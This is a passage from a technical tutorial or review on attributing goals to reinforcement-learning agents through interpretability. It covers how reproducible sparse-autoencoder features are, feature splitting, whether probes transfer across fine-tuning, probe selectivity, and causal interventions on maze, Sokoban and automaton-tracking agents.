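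Choosing a recognised picture would still not prove the activation reading, because the agent might want to touch anything that looks like a coin, which is a goal about the world with a broader target. The switch rules this out by activating the feature without anything that looks like a coin, but the agent must be able to learn or be told what the switch does. An investigator could explain it to a language model, but a small maze agent probably cannot represent its own activations, let alone plan to change them. For such an agent, "it goes towards whatever activates feature 17" may accurately describe its behaviour without describing something it wants.

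Forcing feature 17 to be active is not a substitute for the switch. An agent that wants the activation would stop looking for the coin because it already has what it wants, but an agent that wants the coin might also stop because it now represents the coin as reached. To tell them apart, we need to know whether the agent would choose the forced activation beforehand, knowing that there would be no coin.

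Unless the agent makes that choice, the world reading is the better default, because it explains the same behaviour without assuming that the agent represents its own features. Other people can also check whether the outcome it describes has happened.

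## Checking that the features stay the same when the analysis is repeated

Suppose the investigator's goal hypothesis is "eventually feature 17", and a colleague then trains a second SAE on the same activations. If his dictionary has nothing like feature 17, he has to build his hypothesis from other predicates, and the two of them attribute different goals to the same agent. The problem gets worse if they follow an agent through training and fit a new dictionary at every checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from one stage of training). The formula may then change because the agent's goal has changed, or only because the dictionary has.

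Neurons stay the same when the analysis is repeated, because they are part of the network. Refitting a standard linear probe on the same examples gives much the same direction, though using different examples may not. SAE features can also change when the SAE is retrained, because its loss has many local minima and the random numbers that initialise training, which depend on a "seed", affect which one it reaches.

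### Matching features between dictionaries

An SAE's features have no fixed order, so feature 17 in one SAE doesn't correspond to feature 17 in another. To check whether a feature reappears, the investigator trains several SAEs with different seeds, sizes and training data, and looks for a matching feature in each.

Researchers usually compare two features by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. For directions of length 1, this is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The direction (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96 with (0.8, 0.6) but only 0.6 with (1, 0). At the common threshold of 0.7, only the first pair matches.

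Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use a stricter rule. An algorithm pairs each feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other to maximize total similarity. They run it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, and count a feature as shared only if both runs give it the same counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of features that meet this rule, along with a looser figure, the share with any match above 0.7. Overlap figures based on different rules are not directly comparable.

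Comparing features by direction alone is not enough, because the truth of a predicate depends on when its feature fires. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) discusses a case where two features fire at the same moments but have different directions. Suppose one dictionary has a coin feature with direction (1, 0) and a "coin beside lava" feature with direction (0, 1). When the agent touches a coin beside lava, both fire with strength 1 and add up to (1, 1). A second dictionary could produce the same sum using (1, 0) with strength 3 and (−2, 1) with strength 1. The directions of the two lava features have a similarity of only 0.45, but the features fire at exactly the same moments, so they are the same predicate in a goal hypothesis.

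*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that even where the features' directions are fairly stable, their strengths often are not. The investigator should therefore also run both SAEs on the same recordings and compare when the features fire. The most direct test is to apply the thresholds and compute the F1 score of one predicate as a detector of the other.

### How many features come back

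Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their features. When they trained nine, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared 30% of their features.

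If a goal hypothesis uses three features and each has an independent 42% chance of appearing in a second SAE, the chance that all three appear is only 7%. Even a feature with a clear meaning may not appear in the second SAE. One feature in Paulo and Belrose's study responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. But the feature assigned as its counterpart in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words.

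*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports more encouraging results. The researchers trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, each feature of one SAE had a match in about 75% of the other 95. Just over half of the features had a match in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth in 5% or fewer. The dictionaries were smaller than those of Paulo and Belrose, and the matching rule used only decoder directions, which probably explains part of the difference in results.

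The features that rarely recurred were often about surface details. Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features. Removing them did little damage to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features. When the researchers repeated the analysis on a GPT-2 with random parameters, most of the stable features disappeared, but many of the remaining features had good descriptions. Recurrence is therefore a useful check against the plausible but meaningless features that random networks produce.

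But the filter can also discard important features. The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, so the filter tends to remove rarer features, and a goal may depend on an event that happens once per episode. An unstable feature can also reflect a real distinction. If the network represents a group of related properties in a plane, many pairs of directions describe that plane equally well, and each SAE may pick a different pair. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had their own directions and 20 shared a plane. The SAEs found the same directions almost every time for the 80 but only about a quarter of the time for the 20. In GPT-2 too, the unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of activation space. An investigator who suspects that such a region matters can label some examples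 and train a probe on the region instead of relying on any one SAE feature.

A few extra runs are enough to remove most unreliable features. Suppose a researcher trains ten more SAEs and keeps a feature if at least nine of them contain it. A feature with a 95% chance of appearing in each new SAE passes this test 91% of the time, while one with a 50% chance passes only 1% of the time. The runs must be independent, though. According to Paulo and Belrose, every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed, so agreement between them may be partly due to the shared seed.

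The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For one common design on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2% of the features strictly matched the reference at 5 million activations and 28.9% did at 50 million. For a standard ReLU SAE, the figures were 28.4% and 47.3%. Yet the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference and were often close to it on other standard tests. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that another dictionary would contain the same features.

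Some features remain unstable even with more data. In the GPT-2 study, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

### Feature splitting

Changing the size of the dictionary has a more systematic effect. In a larger dictionary, several narrower features replace one broad feature, which is called feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, it split into three features: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

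In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied how features change with SAE size. They trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features on GPT-2 and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A feature that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that made it worse overlapped with features the smaller SAE already had. They found many of both kinds. In the SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the one with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

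Larger SAE dictionaries also contain features for combinations of simpler features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so two are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can use nine features, one for each combination, and the sparsity penalty favours this solution because only one feature is active at a time.

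To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large one. This split each direction into about four parts on average, many of which resembled features of smaller SAEs. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Together, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

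The same goal can therefore have a short formula in one dictionary and a long one in another. The agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line might satisfy "eventually yellow" in the small dictionary. In the larger one, the formula would have to be "eventually (yellow gem or yellow line or yellow coin)", and a scoring rule that favours short formulas would penalise it. To see whether a feature has split, the investigator can join the narrow features with "or" and check whether the combination is true at the same moments as the broad feature. If it is, she can treat the group as a single predicate.

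### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that this variation does not rule out a fixed set of basic features, which they call atoms. They assume that every activation is a sum of atoms, each with its own direction and a non-negative strength:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

M is the number of atoms, and at most K of them are active at once. The directions are also assumed to differ enough that the strengths can be recovered from h.

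The uniqueness theorem also requires the inputs to include every combination of K atoms, with enough variety in the strengths. Under these conditions, a second dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly cannot do so with fewer than K active features per input. If it has fewer features in total than the first, it must sometimes use at least 2K of them at once. If it has the same size and the same K, it contains the same features in a different order.

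The condition about variety excludes the dictionary of coloured shapes, which would otherwise contradict this because it needs only one active feature where the original needs two. A single "blue square" direction works only if the strengths of "blue" and "square" always have the same ratio. If blue can be strong while square is weak, that direction cannot reproduce every mixture.

Real SAEs are usually too small to hold every atom and reproduce activations only approximately. The recovery principle covers this situation. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common. A dictionary of size m recovers atom i, in both its direction and its firing pattern, whenever

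pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger dictionaries recover more of the list, starting with the most common atoms. The proof assumes that training gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss, that the SAE allows K active features, and that no atom always occurs together with another. A second version of the theorem allows general "parent" atoms that are active whenever one of their "children" is, and guarantees the firing patterns of both.

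The guarantee is weak in practice. If the frequency of the r-th most common atom is proportional to 1/r², the guaranteed number of atoms grows with the square root of the dictionary size m, so quadrupling the dictionary size only doubles the guaranteed number. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more atoms than the guaranteed number.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger SAE. When they matched features by activation instead, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of the directions matched. With principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions, at most 15% matched, so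 similar data alone does not explain the overlap.

Their most surprising prediction is that a broad feature lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough. They tracked the feature for texts starting with "a" and measured how often it fired on three narrower groups:

| Features in the dictionary | Fires on "ab…" | Fires on "ap…" | Fires on "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
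| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated instead of the broad feature in most of these cases, much as in absorption. The broad feature's direction had hardly changed, so comparing directions alone would not have revealed the problem. The largest dictionary contained both the broad feature and the narrow ones.

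The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed more active features in the smaller SAEs, which suggests that overly tight sparsity caused the splitting. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) also attributes incorrect features to the sparsity setting. In its toy models, SAEs mixed the directions of features that tended to occur together, but kept uncorrelated features separate.

However, allowing more active features can also reduce stability. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between seeds when they allowed more active features and when they used larger dictionaries. In the GPT-2 study, raising the number of active features from 32 to 80 increased the share of unstable features from 5% to 12%. The theory is consistent with some of these results, because larger dictionaries add rarer features, and rare features are the hardest to recover. Common features were more likely to recur both in Peng and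 colleagues' tests and in Paulo and Belrose's, though Paulo and Belrose also found frequent features that appeared in only one run.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to agents. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream of language models as a natural next test. The coin-and-wall mazes violate the condition that no atom always occurs with another, because the agent always touches the coin and the wall together. Training an SAE on those recordings does not favor separate features for the coin and the wall, however large the SAE is. An investigator should therefore collect activations from mazes where the coin and the wall are apart before she trains her dictionaries, even though the agent never saw such mazes in training.

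### More stable dictionaries

The type of SAE makes a large difference. The GPT-2 study compared several designs with 16,384 features and about 60 active at a time. "Stable" features came back in at least 95% of runs and "unstable" ones in at most 5%:

| Design | How it limits active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Penalty on total strength | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
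| HierarchicalTopK | Keeps the strongest, at several limits at once | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | Learns a threshold for each feature | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | Keeps the 64 strongest | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable design also reconstructs the activations least accurately. For predicates, some loss of reconstruction may be worth accepting if the lost part does not affect what the agent does.

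Another approach is to restrict where the directions can point. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. To keep this practical, they first condense the data into 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of a matrix C, and learn only the weights W. Their relaxed version adds a small correction Λ:

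D = WC + Λ

On the vision model DINOv2, the average similarity between matched directions from different runs was 0.93 with archetypal SAEs and 0.54 with TopK. Both explained about 89% of the variance. Some of the agreement could come from the set-up, because the dictionary in the published pseudocode starts as a copy of the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres start from the same dictionary. Stability also doesn't show that the directions are useful, since a method could return the same arbitrary directions every time. But archetypal SAEs were also better at separating objects in artificial images where the researchers knew the right answer, with 94% accuracy on DINOv2 compared with 81% for TopK. The experiments covered only vision models.

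Choi, Lim and colleagues (*Beyond SAEs*, 2026) change the encoder instead. A standard SAE computes the feature strengths in one quick pass, whereas their method solves a small optimisation problem for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, this improved the consistency of the directions by 17.6% and of the strengths by 35.9%, relative to the average of six SAE designs. The improvement in the strengths is more relevant for predicates.

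An investigator who has already trained several SAEs can also combine them. In the GPT-2 study, the researchers pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features most likely to recur, and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and contained few unstable features.

### When the model itself changes

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the network, so even a stable dictionary can go out of date. Fitting a new one at each checkpoint brings back the problem of matching features between dictionaries. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid this by training a single SAE on pooled activations from the original model and all later checkpoints. Each feature then has the same direction throughout, and only its activity can change.

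They applied this to a small Qwen2.5 model being trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems. Across 13 checkpoints, most of the change occurred in about ten features. These changes were gradual, and features changed much more in late layers (by at most 0.060 in average strength) than in an early layer (by at most 0.013). The features that grew stronger mostly concerned formatting, such as step breaks and the edges of formulas.

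Other measurements also suggest that reinforcement learning leaves most features in place. *SAEPO* (2026) applied an SAE trained on Qwen3-1.7B-Base to the model before and after reinforcement learning on maths and code. On identical texts, 94.3–97.1% of the 1,000 features that were most frequently active before training were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. This shows that mostly the same features remain frequently active, but not that each one still fires in the same situations. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that models share most of their features with the base model after either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and that the two methods differ mainly in the rare features specific to one model.

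Probes can keep working after larger changes to a model. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to versions fine-tuned on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model or trained to follow instructions. The direction that separates harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The probes can tolerate such rotations because even at 30°, the old direction still captures cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups. Tsatsos could not test reinforcement learning properly because the available checkpoints barely differed from their base models.

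A stable AUROC doesn't show that a predicate still works, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose coin moments score 3, other moments score 1, and the threshold is 2. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 1.5, the order stays the same, but all the scores fall below the threshold and the predicate is never true. The investigator has to check the threshold on labelled examples from the new model, even if the direction still separates coin moments from other moments.

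Dictionaries transfer less reliably. Tsatsos cites earlier work in which an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as an SAE trained on the chat version itself, but the same approach failed for Gemma v1 2B. In another study he cites, the old features remained relevant in chat models but fired in different patterns, which would change whether the predicates built on them are true.

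Transfer also tends to be worst near the output. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), SAEs from a base model worked on its instruction-tuned version at every tested layer except the deepest. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes from base models kept working on the tokens of a text after further training, but worked less well at the position where the model forms its answer. This complicates research on goals, because the most informative features are often close to where the network selects an action.

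One remedy is to realign the activations. The investigator runs the old and new networks on the same recordings and fits a linear map, plus a constant, from the new activations to the old ones. She can then apply the old probe to the converted activations without needing any labels. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that such a map fully restored the probes' performance in all nine cases tested, while a pure rotation recovered only about half of what was lost. A realigned probe still cannot detect a distinction that the network has newly learned, so it is worth occasionally training a new dictionary to look for new features.

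She can also repeat the whole analysis on a single checkpoint with ten dictionaries, to measure how much the formula varies when the agent has not changed. If three of them lead to a different formula, a different formula at the next checkpoint is only weak evidence that the agent's goal has changed.

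## Checking that the model acts on the features

A feature can appear in every dictionary, fit its label perfectly and still have no effect on what the agent does. A goal hypothesis based on such a feature will describe something the network represents but does not act on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never access.

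*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials where a language model answered incorrectly. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer still found the right answer in 73.9% of these trials, compared with about 2% by chance. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found directions in Qwen3 14B that often identified a concept's broader category but only weakly controlled the words the model predicted. In two Llama models, the same kind of direction did both relatively well.

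A probe can also miss information that affects a model's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, replacing the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, even though probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at those positions, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

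### What a probe's accuracy measures

It is tempting to treat a probe's accuracy as the amount of information that an activation contains about a property. The standard measure of that amount, mutual information, is not much help here. A network computes the activation h from the input x, so h cannot contain more information about a property Y than x did:

I(h; Y) ≤ I(x; Y)

A picture of the maze determines where the coin is. An untrained network that preserves all the information in the picture therefore has as much mutual information about the coin's location as the best-trained agent. A probe instead measures usable information, which is how much a given kind of classifier can extract after training on a given number of examples. In the Othello example, non-linear probes extracted the discs' colours far better than linear ones.

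Accuracy therefore depends on the probe as well as the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect when a probe has learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then created a control task by giving each distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. ELMo had no reason to learn these tags, so a probe could succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

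| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising words. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify in the first layer, so the probe's higher accuracy there may not mean that the layer represents parts of speech better.

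For the maze agent, the investigator could randomly label each square of the grid "yes" or "no" and train a probe to detect when the agent is on a "yes" square. If this probe does nearly as well as the one trained to detect "the agent is touching the coin", the coin probe may have memorised the squares where coins appeared in her examples.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its control tag never changes, so the best strategy for the control task is simply to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. It reports a probe that reached 74% on a control task, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the least selective probe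 in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to examine a probe more closely. Even when selectivity is high, further evidence is needed to show that the network uses the information the probe reads.

### Guessing a maze agent's target from probes

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Other researchers later used probes to try to work out what such networks were pursuing. They reasoned that a network that goes to its target without backtracking must have the target's location available where it selects actions, but does not need the locations of other objects there.

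They tested this on three networks: one that goes to the cheese, one that goes to the top-right corner, and one with random parameters. They predicted that probes would locate the cheese better in the later layers of the cheese-seeking network than in the other two networks. They also added a red gem to some mazes and predicted that the middle and later layers of the cheese-seeking network would track the cheese and the mouse but not the gem.

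Both predictions were right. Even the random network's probes scored above the baseline of 0.5, probably because its layers pass on much of the picture, so the comparison networks were essential. The gem's low scores don't seem to be due to its being harder to read than the cheese in the picture itself, because the mouse was harder still but was easy to read from the later layers. The cheese-seeking network also held only about as much information about the gem as the random one.

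The researchers turned this into a simple goal detector. They recorded the network's activations in 1,500 mazes, trained a probe for each object and predicted that the network would go to the object with the higher score. The detector correctly picked the cheese, but it needs a list of candidate targets, and it cannot distinguish "go to the cheese" from "avoid the cheese", since both require the cheese's location. It also could not detect the top-right corner as a goal, because every network tracked the corner. The researchers did not change any activations, so they could not tell whether the network used the locations that the probes found.

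### Redirecting a maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did change the activations in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Their network was trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the top-right corner. Three distances, including the number of steps to the cheese from the square where the two routes split, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. A goal hypothesis for this network would therefore need a condition, such as "the cheese if it is close, otherwise the corner".

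A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. By looking at these grids, the researchers found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. If the network uses these channels only for the cheese's location, replacing their activations with those from another maze should make no difference as long as the cheese is in the same place. Across 200 mazes, 11% of such replacements changed the most likely action at the square where the routes part. When the other maze had its cheese in a different place, 40% did.

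They also compared these channels with 11 random ones, measuring the average change in action probabilities over all the open squares of 30 mazes:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increased the effect only for the cheese channels. But replacing these channels had a sizeable effect even when the cheese stayed in the same place, so they seem to also carry other information. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that these results are weaker than they would expect if the channels tracked only the cheese.

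The most striking edit changed just one of the layer's 32,768 activations. The researchers set a single point in one cheese channel to a large positive value, and the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path to the chosen square and calculated their geometric mean:

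(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13×13 mazes without cheese, this averaged 0.647 for edits to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all 11. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either kind of edit, which suggests that the cheese also affects the network's actions in ways the researchers did not find.

The network moved towards the edited location, so these edits can distinguish approaching the cheese from avoiding it, which the probes could not do. It is less clear that the edits changed the network's goal. Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations without cheese in the maze from the activations with it. Subtracting this vector made the network less likely to go to the cheese, and often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. The edits therefore seem to change where the network represents cheese, or whether it represents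 any, but not its tendency to approach cheese. This makes the feature a good source for the predicate *cheese*, but not for the rest of the formula.

### Changing an agent's plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the game without any built-in planner or model of its rules. They suspected that it planned anyway, using two concepts for each square:

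- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

Each concept has five values: up, down, left, right and never. Both concepts describe the agent's future behaviour, so the researchers labelled their examples by recording what it did in the rest of the episode.

The researchers' linear probes read only the 32 activations at one square, which left little room for the probes to compute a plan themselves. As a check, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the agent's raw view of the square, and it did much worse. When they decoded whole boards, they usually found connected routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent wait five steps before acting, the decoded plans became more accurate as the network kept computing.

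To test whether the agent followed these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random directions of similar size:

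| Layer | Agent's own route: probe directions | Agent's own route: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked about 30% of the time in five of the six comparisons, so a 56.2% success rate is less impressive than it looks by itself. The probe directions still did much better in all six, and the decoded plan changed along with the behaviour.

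This is strong evidence that the agent acts on the features, but the features describe the means rather than the goal. An agent that switches to a longer route still has the goal of getting the box onto a target. The end of a decoded plan is the most useful part for a goal hypothesis, because it shows what the agent is heading for before it gets there. An investigator could check whether plans for many levels end in situations that satisfy the same formula.

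### Goals that need a memory

An agent pursuing a goal with stages has to tell which stage it has reached. For "reach the coin, then come back to the start", the reward machine moves from u₀ to u₁ when the agent touches the coin. The agent also has to remember touching the coin, unless it can see that this has happened, for instance because the coin disappears. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tested whether agents learn such hidden states when they are rewarded only for the final result.

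Each task was a finite automaton, similar to a reward machine, that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads symbols. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, there is a 50% chance that the agent gets to choose the symbol; otherwise, the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol but not the state, and earns a reward of 1 if the episode ends in the "even" state.

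Since Allchin knew the automata, he could calculate the best possible result. In the parity task, an agent that tracks the state controls the last step half the time. It always succeeds when it does and succeeds half the time when it does not, so its success rate is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Random play succeeds half the time, which is 67% of the best result. Agents trained with A2C, a relatively weak learning algorithm, did about as well as random play, and a linear probe for the state did hardly better than guessing. Agents trained with PPO, a stronger algorithm, reached about 80% of the best result, and the state was partly readable. The same type of network learned the state perfectly when Allchin trained it to predict the state directly, so the networks were large enough to do better.

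He then trained agents with PPO on 153 random automata and measured how much of the possible improvement over guessing each probe achieved:

recovery = (a − m) / (1 − m)

Here a is the probe's accuracy and m is the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. For example, if m is 0.4, a probe with an accuracy of 0.7 has a recovery of 0.5. An automaton failed the state probe if its average recovery was below 0.5.

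| Type of automaton | Total | Failed the state probe | State readable, but reward below 85% of the best | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

In a permutation automaton, such as one that tracks parity, no symbol takes two different states to the same next state. Two histories that lead to different states therefore still lead to different states after the same symbols are added to both. If the state instead depends only on the last symbol, earlier symbols don't matter, and the agent needs very little memory. Linear probes don't seem to be the cause of the high failure rate for permutation automata, since 103 of the 106 failures remained when Allchin used non-linear probes.

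Agents rarely earned a high reward when the state was not readable. Among the 106 automata where it was not readable, the median reward was 48% of the best possible, and agents reached 85% on only two. On another 21 automata, the state was readable but the agent still fell short of 85%. From behaviour alone, an investigator could easily mistake such an agent for one that does not know the state or has a different goal.

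A formula for a goal may require memory that the agent lacks. A reward machine tracks which stage of the goal has been reached, so the investigator can evaluate "reach the coin, then come back to the start" on any recording, whether or not the agent remembers touching the coin. To check the agent's memory, she can collect moments when it sees the same picture before and after touching the coin, and train a probe on its activations to tell the earlier moments from the later ones. If the network receives only the current picture and carries nothing over between steps, its activations will be identical and no probe can succeed. She should then look for a goal without stages that explains the behaviour.

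If the network has a memory, a failed probe is weaker evidence, because the information may be in a part of the network the researcher has not probed. Behaviour can also reveal a memory when the agent acts differently in the same situation after two different histories, as in the work of Shehab and colleagues.

A state that can be read from an agent's activations may still not affect its actions. In a task where the symbols had to end in 101, Allchin edited the activations of five separately trained agents to represent a different state. Depending on the agent, the edit produced the action appropriate for the new state in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4–7% for edits of the same size in random directions. In two of the five agents, it worked no better than the random edits. Agents with the same design and training procedure can differ in whether they use a feature, so an investigator has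 to test the network she is studying.

### Limits on what counts as a match

Interventions can also succeed for the wrong reason if the investigator has too much freedom in deciding how activations correspond to variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study a common test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. The test uses an alignment map φ, an invertible function that translates activations into a form where separate parts stand for separate variables of the algorithm:

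```
1. Run the network on inputs A and B and record h_A and h_B.
2. Translate them into z_A = φ(h_A) and z_B = φ(h_B).
3. Copy the part of z_B that stands for the variable into z_A.
4. Translate back with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish.
5. Compare its output with the algorithm's output after the same swap.
```

The share of cases where the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers usually train φ to make this as high as possible.

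A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an agent's activation is a single number h, and it moves left if h is below 2.5 and right otherwise. The background colour of the maze has no effect on its moves. Someone nevertheless proposes that the agent computes v, which is 1 if the background is red, and another variable w, and moves right if exactly one of them is 1. In four mazes, the values are:

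| h | v (red background) | w | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | left |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | left |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | right |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | right |

Let φ be a lookup table that translates each h into the pair (v, w) in its row. To test the proposal, we take v from the second maze and put it into the first. This gives the pair (1, 0), which φ⁻¹ translates into h = 4, and the agent moves right, as the false algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too, so the accuracy is 100%, but only because the lookup table maps each pair to an activation that produces the required move. With a simple threshold on h instead of the table, the proposal would have failed, because no threshold separates 2 and 4 from 1 and 3.

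Sutter and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. If φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, given four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
- Every layer's activation is different for every input.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
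- The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, for the steps of the algorithm.

In their experiments, even networks that could not do the task passed the test. One task was to name the recipient at the end of a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. Using a flexible map, the researchers perfectly matched an algorithm for this task to Pythia language models with random parameters. They also found matches for trained models too small to learn the task. They tested these maps on new examples, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the result. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model.

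Success with a flexible map is therefore weak evidence about the network, while success with a linear map is informative because the map could easily have failed. The strength of the evidence depends largely on how restricted the map is, but nobody has shown that networks store everything linearly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, though it reports no known case of a causal variable stored this way in a pretrained large language model.

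*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear maps can link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More restricted maps, which only rotate the activations, failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

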